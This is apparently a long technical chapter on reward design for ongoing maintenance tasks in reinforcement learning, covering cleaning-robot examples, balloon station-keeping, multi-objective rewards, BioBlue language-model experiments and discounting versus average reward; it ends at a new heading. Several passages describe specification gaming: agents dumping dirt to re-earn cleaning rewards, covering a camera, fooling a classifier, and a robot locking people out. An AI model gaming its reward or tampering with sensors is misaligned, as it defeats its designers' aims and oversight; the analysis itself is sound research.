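Rewarding events is right when the event itself is the result and the agent cannot create the demand for it. For example, a delivered parcel stays delivered, so if a courier agent received 1 on every later step for each delivered parcel, its reward per step would grow forever. A single reward at delivery counts each parcel once. If customers place the orders, the courier can then increase its reward only by delivering more of what they ordered.

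*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (White, 2016) uses a simulated taxi that receives a reward of −1 on every step except when it successfully picks up or drops off a passenger. In a service that runs without end, a separate reward for pick-ups could fail the loop test, because the taxi could collect it repeatedly by letting a passenger out early and picking the same person up again. Rewarding only arrival at the requested destination prevents this.

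In the floor example, rewarding each cleaning works if the dump action is removed. The robot then has to wait for dirt to arrive, and it reaches the next reward soonest by cleaning at once, so the honest policy is best. A penalty of 1 for each dumping would also work, because dumping and then cleaning would net zero, while cleaning dirt that arrived by itself would still earn a reward. A real robot is harder to fix, because it can make a mess by knocking over a plant or driving through mud. The designer would have to anticipate every such action, or have a way to tell whether the robot made the dirt.

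Even an agent that cannot create dirt may have a reason not to prevent it. Suppose the robot can put down a doormat that halves the chance of fresh dirt, from 0.1 to 0.05 per step. The average time between cleanings rises from 11 steps to 21. If the robot is rewarded for each cleaning, the mat cuts its average reward from 1/11 to 1/21 per step, so the robot does not use it. If the robot is rewarded for each clean step, the mat raises its average reward from 10/11 to 20/21. Rewarding repairs is therefore a poor choice where prevention is possible, even if there is no risk of sabotage.

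### What a state-based reward costs

A state-based reward requires measuring the condition all the time. In the footnote that introduced the dirt-carrying agent, Russell and Norvig acknowledged that the cleanliness of the floor is the real aim but is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

Random checks can reduce the amount of inspection needed. If an inspector looks at the floor on a random 1% of steps and gives a reward of 100 whenever it is clean, the expected reward is still 1 per clean step, though individual rewards vary more. The robot must not be able to predict the checks. If the inspector checked every hundredth step, the robot could clean one step beforehand and ignore the floor the rest of the time. It would receive almost exactly 1 per step, more than the honest robot, even though the floor would be clean for only about ten steps in every hundred.

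Ordinary measurement errors distort a reward for a condition less than a reward for a change. If a sensor wrongly reports dirt on 5% of clean steps, the reward for a clean floor falls by 5%. If the robot instead received a reward of 1 whenever the reading went from dirty to clean, the same errors would give it false rewards on nearly 5% of steps, even if the floor never got dirty. That is more than half the rate at which a robot that doesn't exploit the reward does real cleaning.

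Errors that the agent can cause are more serious. A robot that covers the camera so that it always shows a clean floor earns 1 on every step, while the best policy that doesn't tamper with the camera earns 0.91. The robot has to cover the camera only once, and it keeps earning that reward for as long as the cover stays on. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes several real cases like this. One hobbyist trained a Roomba robot vacuum to go fast without hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. In another case, the reward came from an image classifier that judged whether a robot arm had pushed an object onto a marker. The arm found an odd position for which the classifier reported success with probability 1.0, even though the task was not done.

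The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* recommends judging an agent by the states of its environment, because an agent that judged itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself. A camera within the robot's reach brings back part of that problem. Rewarding changes gives no protection, since the robot could produce any number of apparent cleanings by covering and uncovering the lens. The designer has to put the sensor where the robot cannot affect it, or check its readings against another sensor the robot cannot reach. With a state-based reward, the robot also loses the reward for every future clean step if a person switches it off, so the designer has to account for this loss when setting the value of shutdown.

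## Setting target ranges and balancing several quantities

The cleaning robot's floor is either clean or dirty, so a reward of 1 or 0 covers every case. A room's temperature or a shop's stock can be too high or too low, by a little or a lot, so the designer has to decide how the reward should change with distance from the target.

### Three shapes of reward

Suppose a house should stay between 20 and 26 °C, and x is its temperature. Three common rewards are:

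- All or nothing: 1 if 20 ≤ x ≤ 26, otherwise 0
- Graded: 0 inside the range, and −1 for each degree outside it
- Squared distance from a set point: −(x − 23)²

| Temperature (°C) | All or nothing | Graded | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20.1 | 1 | 0 | −8.41 |
| 19.9 | 0 | −0.1 | −9.61 |
| 15 | 0 | −5 | −64 |
| 5 | 0 | −15 | −324 |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, the agent loses the whole reward when the temperature drops from 20.1 to 19.9 °C but gains nothing by moving further inside the range. If the reward also penalizes energy use, the agent will keep the house just above 20 °C in winter, with only as much margin as the temperature fluctuations justify. Every temperature outside the range earns 0, so if the boiler can only reach 19 °C during a cold snap, the agent does best to switch the heating off, even if the house cools to 5 °C.

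The graded reward gives the agent a reason to keep heating in the cold snap, as long as the energy penalty per degree is less than 1. If that penalty is 1.2, the agent has no reason to heat a house that is below 20 °C, however cold it gets, because the tenth degree below 20 °C adds the same penalty as the first. The penalty can also rise faster on one side than on the other. Alibaba's simulated loss, for example, is graded around a single point, with a penalty of 0.9 per missing unit and 0.1 per leftover unit. In the simplest case, with one order and one day of uncertain demand, the best stock level under these penalties is the one with a 90% chance of meeting demand.

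A penalty equal to the squared distance from a set point increases smoothly, with no boundary at the limits of the acceptable range. With a set point of 23 °C, a drop from 23 to 22 °C adds 1 to the penalty, while a drop from 16 to 15 °C adds 15, so the agent corrects large errors first and tolerates small ones. If each degree of heating also adds a penalty of 1 per step, the agent settles at 22.5 °C, where the penalty for slightly more heating equals the resulting reduction in the distance penalty. It also uses energy to correct differences within the acceptable range, which is wasteful unless the set point itself matters.

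### The balloon reward

Loon, an Alphabet company that provided internet access from stratospheric balloons until 2021, used a reward that combines an all-or-nothing range with a graded fall outside it. Each balloon had to stay within 50 km of a ground station. The balloons had no means of pushing themselves sideways, so a controller could only make them rise or sink to catch a useful wind. Bellemare and colleagues described the learned controller in *Nature* in 2020. Saunders, Saeedi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation*, write out its reward for distance. If d is the distance from the station in kilometres, the reward is

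1 if d < 50, and otherwise 0.4 × 2^(−(d − 50)/τ)

τ is the distance over which the reward outside the circle halves. If τ is 100 km, for example, a balloon earns 0.4 just outside the circle, 0.2 at 150 km and 0.1 at 250 km. The drop from 1 to 0.4 creates a strong incentive to stay inside, and the gradual decline creates an incentive to return from far away. The reward is constant inside the circle, so the controller gains nothing by spending power to reach the centre.

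*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes two tests of learned balloon controllers against StationSeeker, a controller that Loon's engineers had tuned by hand for years. Over Peru in July 2019, a balloon with a learned controller stayed consistently closer to its target than a nearby balloon with StationSeeker. The second test, over the Pacific, lasted 39 days and included nearly 3,000 flight hours under the learned controller, which kept balloons in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. Balloons under StationSeeker tended to rush towards the target, fly past it and turn back, while those under the learned controller mostly drifted within the permitted area.

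Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, describe a case where StationSeeker heads straight for the centre and the wind pushes it out, while the learned controller stays in range longer by keeping near the edge. Saunders and colleagues regard similar behaviour as a fault. They worked with cheaper latex balloons, which steer by releasing helium and dropping sand and cannot replace either. With the flat reward, their agent flew around the edge of the circle to collect more steps inside it. They trained another agent with a reward that fell from about 1 at the centre to about 0.7 at the edge.

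On the training winds, both agents spent about 45 steps inside the circle. On winds from a later month, the agent with the flat reward averaged 14.11 steps inside and reached the circle in 29% of flights, while the agent with the sloped reward averaged 23.20 steps and reached it in 49%. Saunders and colleagues trained only one agent with each reward, so luck in training may explain part of the gap. Still, an agent near the edge relies on its predictions of the wind, and a slope inside the range encourages it to stay farther from the edge in case they are wrong.

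Penalising squared distance would also pull a balloon towards the centre, but it can favour a balloon that spends less time in range. Suppose one balloon is always 60 km from the station, while another spends 90% of its time at 40 km and 10% at 200 km. The first is never in range, but it receives the smaller penalty because its mean squared distance is 3,600 km², compared with 5,440 km² for the second. With τ at 100 km, the balloon reward ranks them correctly, giving the first about 0.37 per step and the second about 0.91.

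Squared distance can still work well in practice. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a penalty for low battery in a program that plans 12 hours ahead and replans every 72 minutes. The program improves each plan through small adjustments. Most of these would not change an all-or-nothing reward, because they rarely move the balloon across the edge of the target range. In 10,000 simulated two-day flights, the program kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Loon's learned controller.

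One controller planned during the flight and the other had learned its policy beforehand, so this result does not show that squared distance is the better reward. The planner also scored higher on the learned controller's reward, which includes a term for safe power use, by 513 to 426. Pasetsky and colleagues infer that the reward did not limit the learned controller's performance. They suspect its neural network or its training, but their experiments could not separate the two. When they roughly tripled the usual error in the wind forecasts, the planner no longer outperformed the learned controller.

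### Several quantities at once

Most maintenance jobs involve more than one quantity. Suppose an agent looks after two supplies, and 5 units of each are enough. If the reward is the total number of units, 10 and 0 earns the same as 5 and 5, so a surplus of one supply makes up for having none of the other. If the reward counts at most 5 units of each supply, 10 and 0 earns only 5, while 5 and 5 still earns 10.

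| Units of each supply | Plain sum | Each capped at 5 | Minus squared deviations from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 5 | −50 |
| 9 and 5 | 14 | 10 | −16 |
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 5 | −25 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 | 5 | −12.5 |

Caps remove the incentive to hoard, but they don't protect either supply when there isn't enough for both. With five units in total, holding 5 and 0 earns the same reward as holding 2.5 and 2.5, so an agent that can reach one store more easily will neglect the other. Penalising squared deviations from the target makes the agent share the shortage, because each missing unit adds a larger penalty than the one before. It also penalises the surplus in 9 and 5, which is right for a temperature but usually wrong for spare parts. For such supplies, the designer can penalise only the squared shortfall. Then 9 and 5 incurs no penalty, and an even shortage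 still scores better than an uneven one.

All these rewards still add quantities together, so the designer has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. The designer can instead set a separate requirement for each long-run average, such as at least 5 units of each supply, and look for the policy that uses the least energy while meeting both. A learning agent can work towards this by giving each shortfall a weight in the reward, raising the weight while the average is below the requirement and lowering it while the average is above. Once the weight reaches zero, a further surplus adds no reward. If no policy can meet the requirement, such as keeping a floor clean on 95% of steps, the weight rises without limit.

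Averages also let a surplus at one time offset a shortage at another. An agent that alternates between having 10 units of the first supply with none of the second and having the reverse averages 5 of each, although one store is always empty. Requiring both supplies to be at 5 or more on, say, 90% of steps rules this out. An average gives even less protection when a loss is permanent. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), for example, language-model agents harvested a shared stock sustainably in ordinary rounds and then took nearly all of it in a single round.

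### The BioBlue experiments

An agent can also fail to balance quantities even when its reward clearly favours balance. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested this by giving two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple control tasks in text form. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps per task. At every step, it received the rules, the current state, and the full history of observations, actions and rewards, and it answered with one or two whole numbers.

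In the simplest task, the model had to hold one level near a target. At each step it could add any number of units but not remove any. The level also changed by a random whole number from −5 to 3, averaging −1, so the model needed to add about one unit per step and wait whenever the level was too high. It earned 1 for each unit added. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 times the whole distance, so the penalty jumped from 0 at 10 units to 110 at 11. Adding units without limit would therefore lose far more than it earned.

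Both models largely succeeded at this. The next task had two independent levels, each with its own target, range and rewards. The model saw the rewards for each level separately and never as a sum. In this task, both models sometimes pushed one level far above its range or neglected one of the levels.

In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels in range through step 41. From step 42 it kept adding to the second level, which was 227 units above its target by step 100, while the first stayed in range. In another run the trouble began at step 8, and from step 31 the model usually added 5 more units than it had in the previous step. At step 99 it added 325 units and earned 325, but the level was 10,984 units above the target, so the penalty was 109,840.

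In a third task, the model could divide up to ten units per step between two running totals. Each unit added to a total earned less than the one before, and a penalty grew with the gap between the totals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total on every step from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. On the last step it earned less than 1 for the units and lost 460 for the imbalance. Telling the models to balance the totals improved their performance, but in one run GPT-4o mini still put everything into a single total from step 6.

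The remaining task was to harvest a stock that holds at most 20 units and regrows faster when more of it is left. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little. GPT-4o mini ended one run repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units with the stock at its limit, when it could have taken 5 every step indefinitely. In a related test, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that groups of language models exhausted a shared resource within 250 steps, while human groups sustained one for 1,000.

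Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that lost context does not explain these failures. The models' context windows, which limit how much text they can process at once, were far from full. The failures followed patterns and often came after tens of good steps, and the models managed a single level over runs of the same length. This is good evidence against a full context window or general incoherence, but a long history can do harm without filling the window. One of the paper's hypotheses is that the models increasingly continued the pattern of their recent answers instead of following the instructions. The additions that grew by 5 fit this hypothesis well. A later abstract of *BioBlue* also favours it, but leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives. Removing the history would be a useful test, since the models need only the current levels to choose an action.

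Pihlakas and Kuriakose also hypothesise that training on plain sums of rewards teaches language models to favour one objective and neglect the rest. They suggest training with diminishing returns for each objective instead, but they did not train any models to test this.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, gives no failure rates. Some runs succeeded to the end, and the printed logs are selected examples of failure that the researchers labelled by hand. In the discussion under their online summary, they defend reading individual logs, arguing that averages hide failures because these begin at different steps and affect either quantity. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the runs that left the range. In the same discussion, a reader objected to the term "utility monster", and the team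 changed it to "runaway optimiser".

The design has other limits. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The prompt asked for the best rewards and the model earned 1 for every unit added, which may have encouraged excess, although the same reward caused no such problem when there was only one level to maintain. The most important limit for a reward designer is that the models were not trained on these rewards. The experiments show that a model can ignore a reward it reads in a prompt, but they don't show what an agent would learn from training on it.

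### Whether a bounded reward is enough

Pihlakas and colleagues also cite Pihlakas's argument that goals with a target range are safer, because an agent has less reason to take extreme measures when more is not better. This is right about amounts, since an agent that earns nothing for a sixth unit has no reason to acquire a million. But the agent can still gain by making the fifth unit more certain.

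The cleaning robot's reward is at most 1 per step, and the intended policy averages 0.91. If the robot could stop all dirt by locking everyone out of the room, it would earn 1 per step. The bound limits the gain to 0.09 per step, but that still makes locking the door the best policy if nothing else penalizes it.

The designer can shrink this incentive by capping the long-run share of clean steps instead of the reward on each step. Suppose the robot gets the maximum reward for any share of 90% or more. The honest policy already reaches 91%, so locking the door earns no extra reward, and even a tiny penalty for it makes the honest policy better. However, the robot may let the share fall to 90%.

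Some incentive to lock people out returns if the robot is unsure how much dirt to expect. If dirt arrived with probability 0.25 per step instead of 0.1, the honest policy would keep the floor clean only 80% of the time. A robot that gives this a 1% chance expects an average shortfall of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which it could avoid by locking the door now. A penalty of more than 0.001 per step for locking people out would be enough to remove this incentive, compared with more than 0.09 when only the per-step reward is capped.

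## Adding up reward over an endless run

A reward function scores one step at a time. To compare policies, the agent also has to combine the scores of all future steps. The two usual ways to do this, discounting later rewards and averaging the reward per step, can lead it to choose different policies.

### The two objectives

Under discounting, the value of a state s, written v_γ(s), is the expected return of a run that starts there.

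The average reward is the expected total over n steps, divided by n, as n grows without limit:

r̄ = lim E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁] / n

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step that begins with a clean floor. The honest policy's average reward is 10/11 from either start, but its discounted values depend on the start:

v_γ(clean) = 1 + γ(0.9 v_γ(clean) + 0.1 v_γ(dirty))

v_γ(dirty) = γ v_γ(clean)

With γ at 0.99, a clean start is worth 90.99 and a dirty one 90.08.

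The best achievable average can also depend on where the agent starts, if it cannot travel between some parts of the world. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) avoid this in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes states it can never leave, such as a permanent breakdown.

### Differential values

An agent needs to know more than its average reward, because the average doesn't tell it which state is better to be in. The differential value fills this gap. It is the expected sum of all later rewards after subtracting the average from each one:

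v(s) = E[(r₀ − r̄) + (r₁ − r̄) + (r₂ − r̄) + …]

This sum converges for the honest robot. For a robot that dumps and cleans on alternate steps, the running total switches between 1/2 and 0 forever, and the differential value is the midpoint, 1/4.

The differential values under a policy satisfy the average-reward Bellman equation, which relates each state to the one after it:

v(s) = (expected reward in s) − r̄ + (expected v of the next state)

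For the honest policy this gives two equations:

v(clean) = 1 − r̄ + 0.9 v(clean) + 0.1 v(dirty)

v(dirty) = 0 − r̄ + v(clean)

The equation for the dirty floor gives v(clean) − v(dirty) = r̄, and the equation for the clean floor rearranges to 0.1 × (v(clean) − v(dirty)) = 1 − r̄. Together they give 0.1r̄ = 1 − r̄, so r̄ = 10/11, the same figure as before. A clean start is therefore worth 10/11 more than a dirty one. The difference equals the average reward for one step because a robot that starts on a dirty floor takes one step to clean it and is then in the same position as a robot that starts on a clean floor.

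The equations determine only the difference between the two values, since they still hold if you add the same number to both. If the values must also average zero over the states the robot visits, they are 0.083 for clean and −0.826 for dirty.

The agent can choose actions using this difference alone. Dumping dirt on a clean floor gives up a 0.9 chance of a clean floor on the next step, which loses 0.9 × 10/11, or about 0.82. Waiting when the floor is dirty loses 10/11. The honest policy avoids both losses.

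*Demystifying Discounting* (Naik, 2024) explains that when γ is close to 1, a discounted value is approximately r̄/(1 − γ) plus the differential value. For the clean floor at γ = 0.99, these terms are 90.91 and 0.08. The large term is the same for every state, so it does not affect the choice of action. At γ = 0.999, the large term is 909, while the difference between clean and dirty is still only 0.91. A learner has to estimate the large term accurately to detect this small difference. Reward centering reduces the problem by subtracting the average reward during learning.

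### One step of differential Q-learning

The robot can learn the average and the differential values at the same time without knowing how likely dirt is. Wan, Naik and Sutton's algorithm, differential Q-learning, keeps a table of Q-values and one number R̄, its estimate of the best average reward. After each step it computes an error:

δ = reward − R̄ + (highest Q in the new state) − (Q of the action just taken)

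It then adds αδ to the Q-value of that action and ηαδ to R̄, where α and η are small positive numbers that set the speed of learning.

Suppose that partway through training R̄ is 0.8, the Q-value of waiting on a clean floor is 0.5, and the highest Q-value on a dirty floor is −0.2. The robot waits on a clean floor, earns 1, and finds the floor dirty on the next step. The error is

δ = 1 − 0.8 + (−0.2) − 0.5 = −0.5

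With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the Q-value of waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and R̄ falls from 0.8 to 0.775. R̄ falls even though the robot just earned more than 0.8, because the error also includes the value lost when the floor got dirty.

A simpler method would set R̄ to a running average of the rewards received. But a learning agent has to try actions it believes are bad, which lowers its rewards. If the robot picks one of its three actions at random on 10% of steps and otherwise follows the honest policy, the floor is clean on only 88% of steps, so the running average settles at 0.88. With correct Q-values and R̄ at 10/11, δ averages zero for every action, even dumping, so exploration does not lower the estimate.

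The algorithm converges if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. In *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025) report that earlier proofs for this family of algorithms, including those by Wan, Naik and Sutton, had a gap, which they closed in a companion paper. The guarantee holds only when the agent stores its value estimates in a table, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

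Wan, Naik and Sutton tested the algorithm on a simulated queue for ten servers, where the agent accepted or rejected customers who each offered a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8. Over 80,000 steps, the average reward typically rose from about 2.2, the result of accepting everyone, to about 2.6. The best possible average was close to 2.7, and the agent was still taking random actions 10% of the time. The results varied little with α and η. An older algorithm, RVI Q-learning, estimates the average from the Q-value of a reference state and action that the designer picks. RVI Q-learning did as well with a good reference but much worse with one that rarely occurred, and a designer may not know in advance which situations will be common.

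### What a service is worth

The two objectives can recommend different amounts of upkeep. Suppose the robot can have a service that costs 3 now and saves 0.1 on every later step. The discounted saving is

0.1 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.1γ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, this is 0.9, so the robot refuses the service. At γ = 0.99, it is 9.9, so the robot accepts. The break-even point is γ = 3/3.1, or about 0.968. Someone who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.95 to speed up training may not notice that the robot will now refuse the service.

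Under average reward, the robot always buys the service. Its one-off cost averages 3/n per step over n steps, which approaches zero as n grows, while the saving stays at 0.1 per step. Any one-off cost averages out to zero in this way on an endless run, so the robot would even pay 3 million for the service. If each step lasts a minute, it would take 57 years to recover that cost.

This extravagance depends on a benefit that lasts forever. If the effect of the service wears off after N steps and the robot has to buy it again, the cost is 3/N per step, and average reward favours buying only if N is above 30. With γ at 0.99, N has to be at least 36, so the two objectives nearly agree. With γ at 0.9, the robot would still refuse to buy, however long the effect lasted. Cleaning is also a recurring cost, and the highest worthwhile cost of a cleaning is 4.7 at γ = 0.9, 9.9 at γ = 0.999 and 10 under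 average reward.

If γ is too low, an agent can put off a necessary job forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row. The agent can stay at one end at a cost of 1 per step, or walk to the goal at the other end, where costs stop. The walk takes five steps, which cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 15. Without discounting, walking therefore costs less than staying for more than 15 steps. But for any γ between 0 and about 0.916, staying forever has a lower discounted cost than walking, so the agent never leaves.

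### The case against discounting

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting has a deeper problem, even for a designer who accepts these effects and treats γ as a statement of how much the future matters. A policy is optimal under discounting if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can represent every possible policy. But large problems require function approximation, in which a neural network or another compact formula replaces the table and can represent only some policies. One of these policies may then have a higher value than another in some states and a lower value in others, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

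The cleaning robot shows the problem if its dirt sensor fails. Suppose it also has no memory, so it has to clean with the same probability on every step, and each cleaning costs 0.5. With γ at 0.9, its options include:

| Probability of cleaning | Value from a clean floor | Value from a dirty floor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 6.58 | 4.12 | 0.586 |
| 0.35 | 6.47 | 4.49 | 0.603 |
| 0.44 | 6.26 | 4.56 | 0.595 |

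The best probability is 0.24 if the floor starts clean and 0.44 if it starts dirty. No single probability is best in both cases, so the robot has no optimal policy in the discounted sense. Average reward gives each policy one number for both starting states, and the best probability is then 0.35.

The designer can repair the discounted objective by taking a weighted average of the values, but then has to choose the weights. Naik and colleagues reject weighting by where the run starts, since a long-lived agent may never see its starting state again. The natural alternative is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it under the policy. They show that this gives

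weighted average of v_γ(s) = r̄/(1 − γ)

For the robot that cleans with probability 0.35, the floor is clean on 78% of steps, so the weighted value is 0.78 × 6.47 + 0.22 × 4.49, or about 6.03. This is ten times the robot's average reward. That factor, 1/(1 − γ), is the same for every policy, so maximising the weighted value also maximises average reward, whatever γ is.

Even so, ordinary discounted algorithms do not always maximise average reward. Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, and that choice depends on γ. In Naik and colleagues' example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a route that earns 1 immediately and one that earns 2 after a delay of five steps. If both routes take five steps and the 2 arrives on the last step, the agent takes the route that earns 1 whenever γ is below 0.84, earning 0.2 per step instead of 0.4.

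A discounted objective is incomplete without weights, but weighting by the starting state completes it. *Policy Gradient for Continuing Tasks in Non-stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Paternain, Bazerque and Ribeiro, 2020) uses this objective, which suits a designer who cares most about the early part of a run. The practical loss can also be small. In the robot's case, choosing 0.24 instead of 0.35 lowers the average reward by about 3%.

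### How high a discount factor is high enough

If the agent can represent every policy, a designer can get the best average reward from a discounted algorithm by setting γ high enough. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that stays optimal for all γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik add in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* (2023) that each such process has a threshold below 1, and that when γ is above it, every discounted-optimal policy also has the best average reward.

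The proof uses the fact that a policy's discounted value is one polynomial in γ divided by another, so the values of two policies cross only finitely many times unless they are identical. A finite world has finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so there is a last crossing, and the ranking of these policies is the same for every γ above it.

Below the threshold, the best policy can change more than once. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent can get a reward of 1 now, or get nothing now, 6 on the next step and −8 on the step after. The delayed option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, so the best choice switches twice as γ rises. They also show that two policies can alternate as the best one any number of times. So a designer who raises γ a few times and sees no change in the policy can't conclude that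 γ has passed the threshold.

The threshold can be extremely close to 1. For the 3-million service it is about 1 − 1/30,000,000. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one or two players move and chance may affect the result. It cites earlier proofs that with n states, 1/(1 − γ) may have to be on the order of 2^(n/3) before discounted-optimal policies are sure to satisfy Blackwell's criterion. For 90 states, that is about a billion. If chance plays no part and the designer wants only the best average reward, it is enough for 1/(1 − γ) to reach 8Wn³, where rewards are whole numbers and W is the largest. With 90 states and rewards of 0 or 1, this is 5.8 million.

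These are worst cases, and on the robot's floor any γ above 0 gives the honest policy if cleaning carries no penalty. But the designer usually can't calculate the threshold without knowing the transition probabilities, and setting γ very high just in case can require much more data. For some learning methods, the amount needed grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by a thousand.

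### What average reward ignores

Average reward has the opposite weakness, since nothing that happens in a finite stretch of time affects it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that acts badly for its first 10,000 steps and well afterwards has the same average reward as one that acts well throughout.

Paternain and colleagues give an example with positions numbered 0 to 10, where the agent earns 1 per step at position 10, where it stays once it arrives, and nothing elsewhere. Starting from position 0, an agent that always moves right arrives in 10 steps, while one that moves left or right at random takes 110 on average. Both have a long-run average reward of 1, but the direct route scores higher under any discounted objective.

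This objection is weaker for maintenance, where the condition keeps lapsing. If the robot cleans a dirty floor with probability 1/2 on each step, dirt stays for two steps on average instead of one, and the average reward falls from 10/11 to 10/12. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about learning. In a world that keeps changing, slow learners lose reward after every change, which lowers their average reward.

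Rare failures still count for little. If the power fails once in 100,000 steps, an agent that takes 100 steps to recover loses less than 0.001 per step compared with one that takes 10. That difference may be too small for a learner to detect. If long outages matter more than this, the designer has to build that into the reward, for instance with a penalty that grows with each step of an outage.

### Breaking ties by early reward

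Bias optimality uses differential value, also called bias, to break ties in average reward. A bias-optimal policy has the best average reward and, among the policies that share it, the highest differential value in every state. In Paternain and colleagues' example, position 0 has a differential value of −10 under the direct policy and −110 under the random one, so the direct policy ranks higher.

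Bias can still leave policies tied. Suppose two policies differ only in that one receives an extra reward of 1 now and the other five steps later. Their averages and totals are the same, so they have the same bias. Blackwell optimality requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor γ below 1 that is close enough to 1. It favors the policy with the earlier reward because 1 is greater than γ⁵.

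These criteria are levels on one scale, called n-discount optimality. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) places average reward at level −1 and bias at level 0, with each level breaking ties left by the one below. A policy optimal at every level is Blackwell-optimal. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), Veinott showed in 1969 that being optimal at levels up to the number of states is enough. Allamigeon and colleagues have since lowered that limit to roughly the square root of the number of states, if the rewards are not too large.

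Applied to the service, which saves 0.1 per step unless it is useless, the criteria give these decisions:

| Objective | Service for 3 | Service for 3 million | Useless service for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Buy | Refuse | Refuse |
| Average reward | Buy | Buy | Indifferent |
| Bias or Blackwell optimality | Buy | Buy | Refuse |

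Bias optimality also makes the robot buy a useful service at once, whereas under average reward, buying it today and buying it in a million steps score the same. Neither refinement limits how much the robot will spend, because both only choose between policies with equal averages, and the 3-million service raises the average. A designer who wants to limit such spending needs a fixed γ below 1, a budget, or a realistic limit on how long the benefit lasts.

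### Actions that take different amounts of time

So far we have assumed that every action takes one step. When jobs vary in length, as real ones do, the agent should maximise reward per unit of time. Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, define this rate as the expected total reward divided by the expected total duration, over a long run.

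Suppose an agent alternates between a job that earns 3 in one minute and a job that earns 9 in nine minutes. It earns 12 in ten minutes, a rate of 1.2 per minute. Averaging the two jobs' rates, 3 and 1, would wrongly give 2, because it weights one minute at the high rate the same as nine minutes at the low rate. Reward per decision is an even worse objective, because the agent would always choose the long job for its larger reward, although the short job earns three times as much per minute.

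To learn with unequal durations, the agent subtracts the rate multiplied by the duration of the action, instead of subtracting the average once:

δ = reward − R̄ × duration + (highest Q in the new state) − (Q of the action just taken)

At a rate of 1.2, the short job contributes 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and the long one 9 − 10.8 = −1.8. The long job's reward would have to exceed 10.8 to justify the time it takes.

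*A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, by Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), proposes using the harmonic mean when rewards and durations drift over time. The harmonic mean correctly averages speeds over equal distances, so a car that covers the same distance at 20 km/h and then at 40 km/h averages 26.7 km/h. It would average reward rates correctly if every job earned the same reward, but jobs rarely do. For the two jobs above, the harmonic mean of 3 and 1 is 1.5, while the correct rate is 1.2. The paper defines the rate as total reward over total duration, and its first theorem shows that the harmonic mean generally gives a different number. It argues that dividing average reward by average duration ignores any link between a job's reward and its duration, but this division gives the ratio of totals, which is correct whether or not they are linked.

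The method learned the better action more often than two older algorithms in a simulated world with drifting rewards and durations. On Bitcoin prices, it did better in most comparisons when larger rewards took longer, but had no advantage when durations were random. It may therefore be a useful heuristic for spotting trends, but it doesn't measure reward per unit of time. When the rate drifts, a designer can still use the correct formula by dividing a recent average of rewards by a recent average of durations, as the older algorithm Relaxed-SMART does.

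Durations are also often random. Yu and colleagues proved that a form of Q-learning still converges if the agent estimates the expected durations from experience. Saha and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of two related algorithms shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k after k rounds of updates. However, each round updates every action in every state, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot that is in one state at a time.

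When a long action consists of smaller steps, the agent can avoid estimating durations. One algorithm that Saha and colleagues analyse updates its values after every small step, subtracting R̄ each time. A ten-minute cleaning job then counts as ten one-minute steps, with a chance after each that the job ends and the agent chooses again.

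## Penalising side effects without making the agent undo its work

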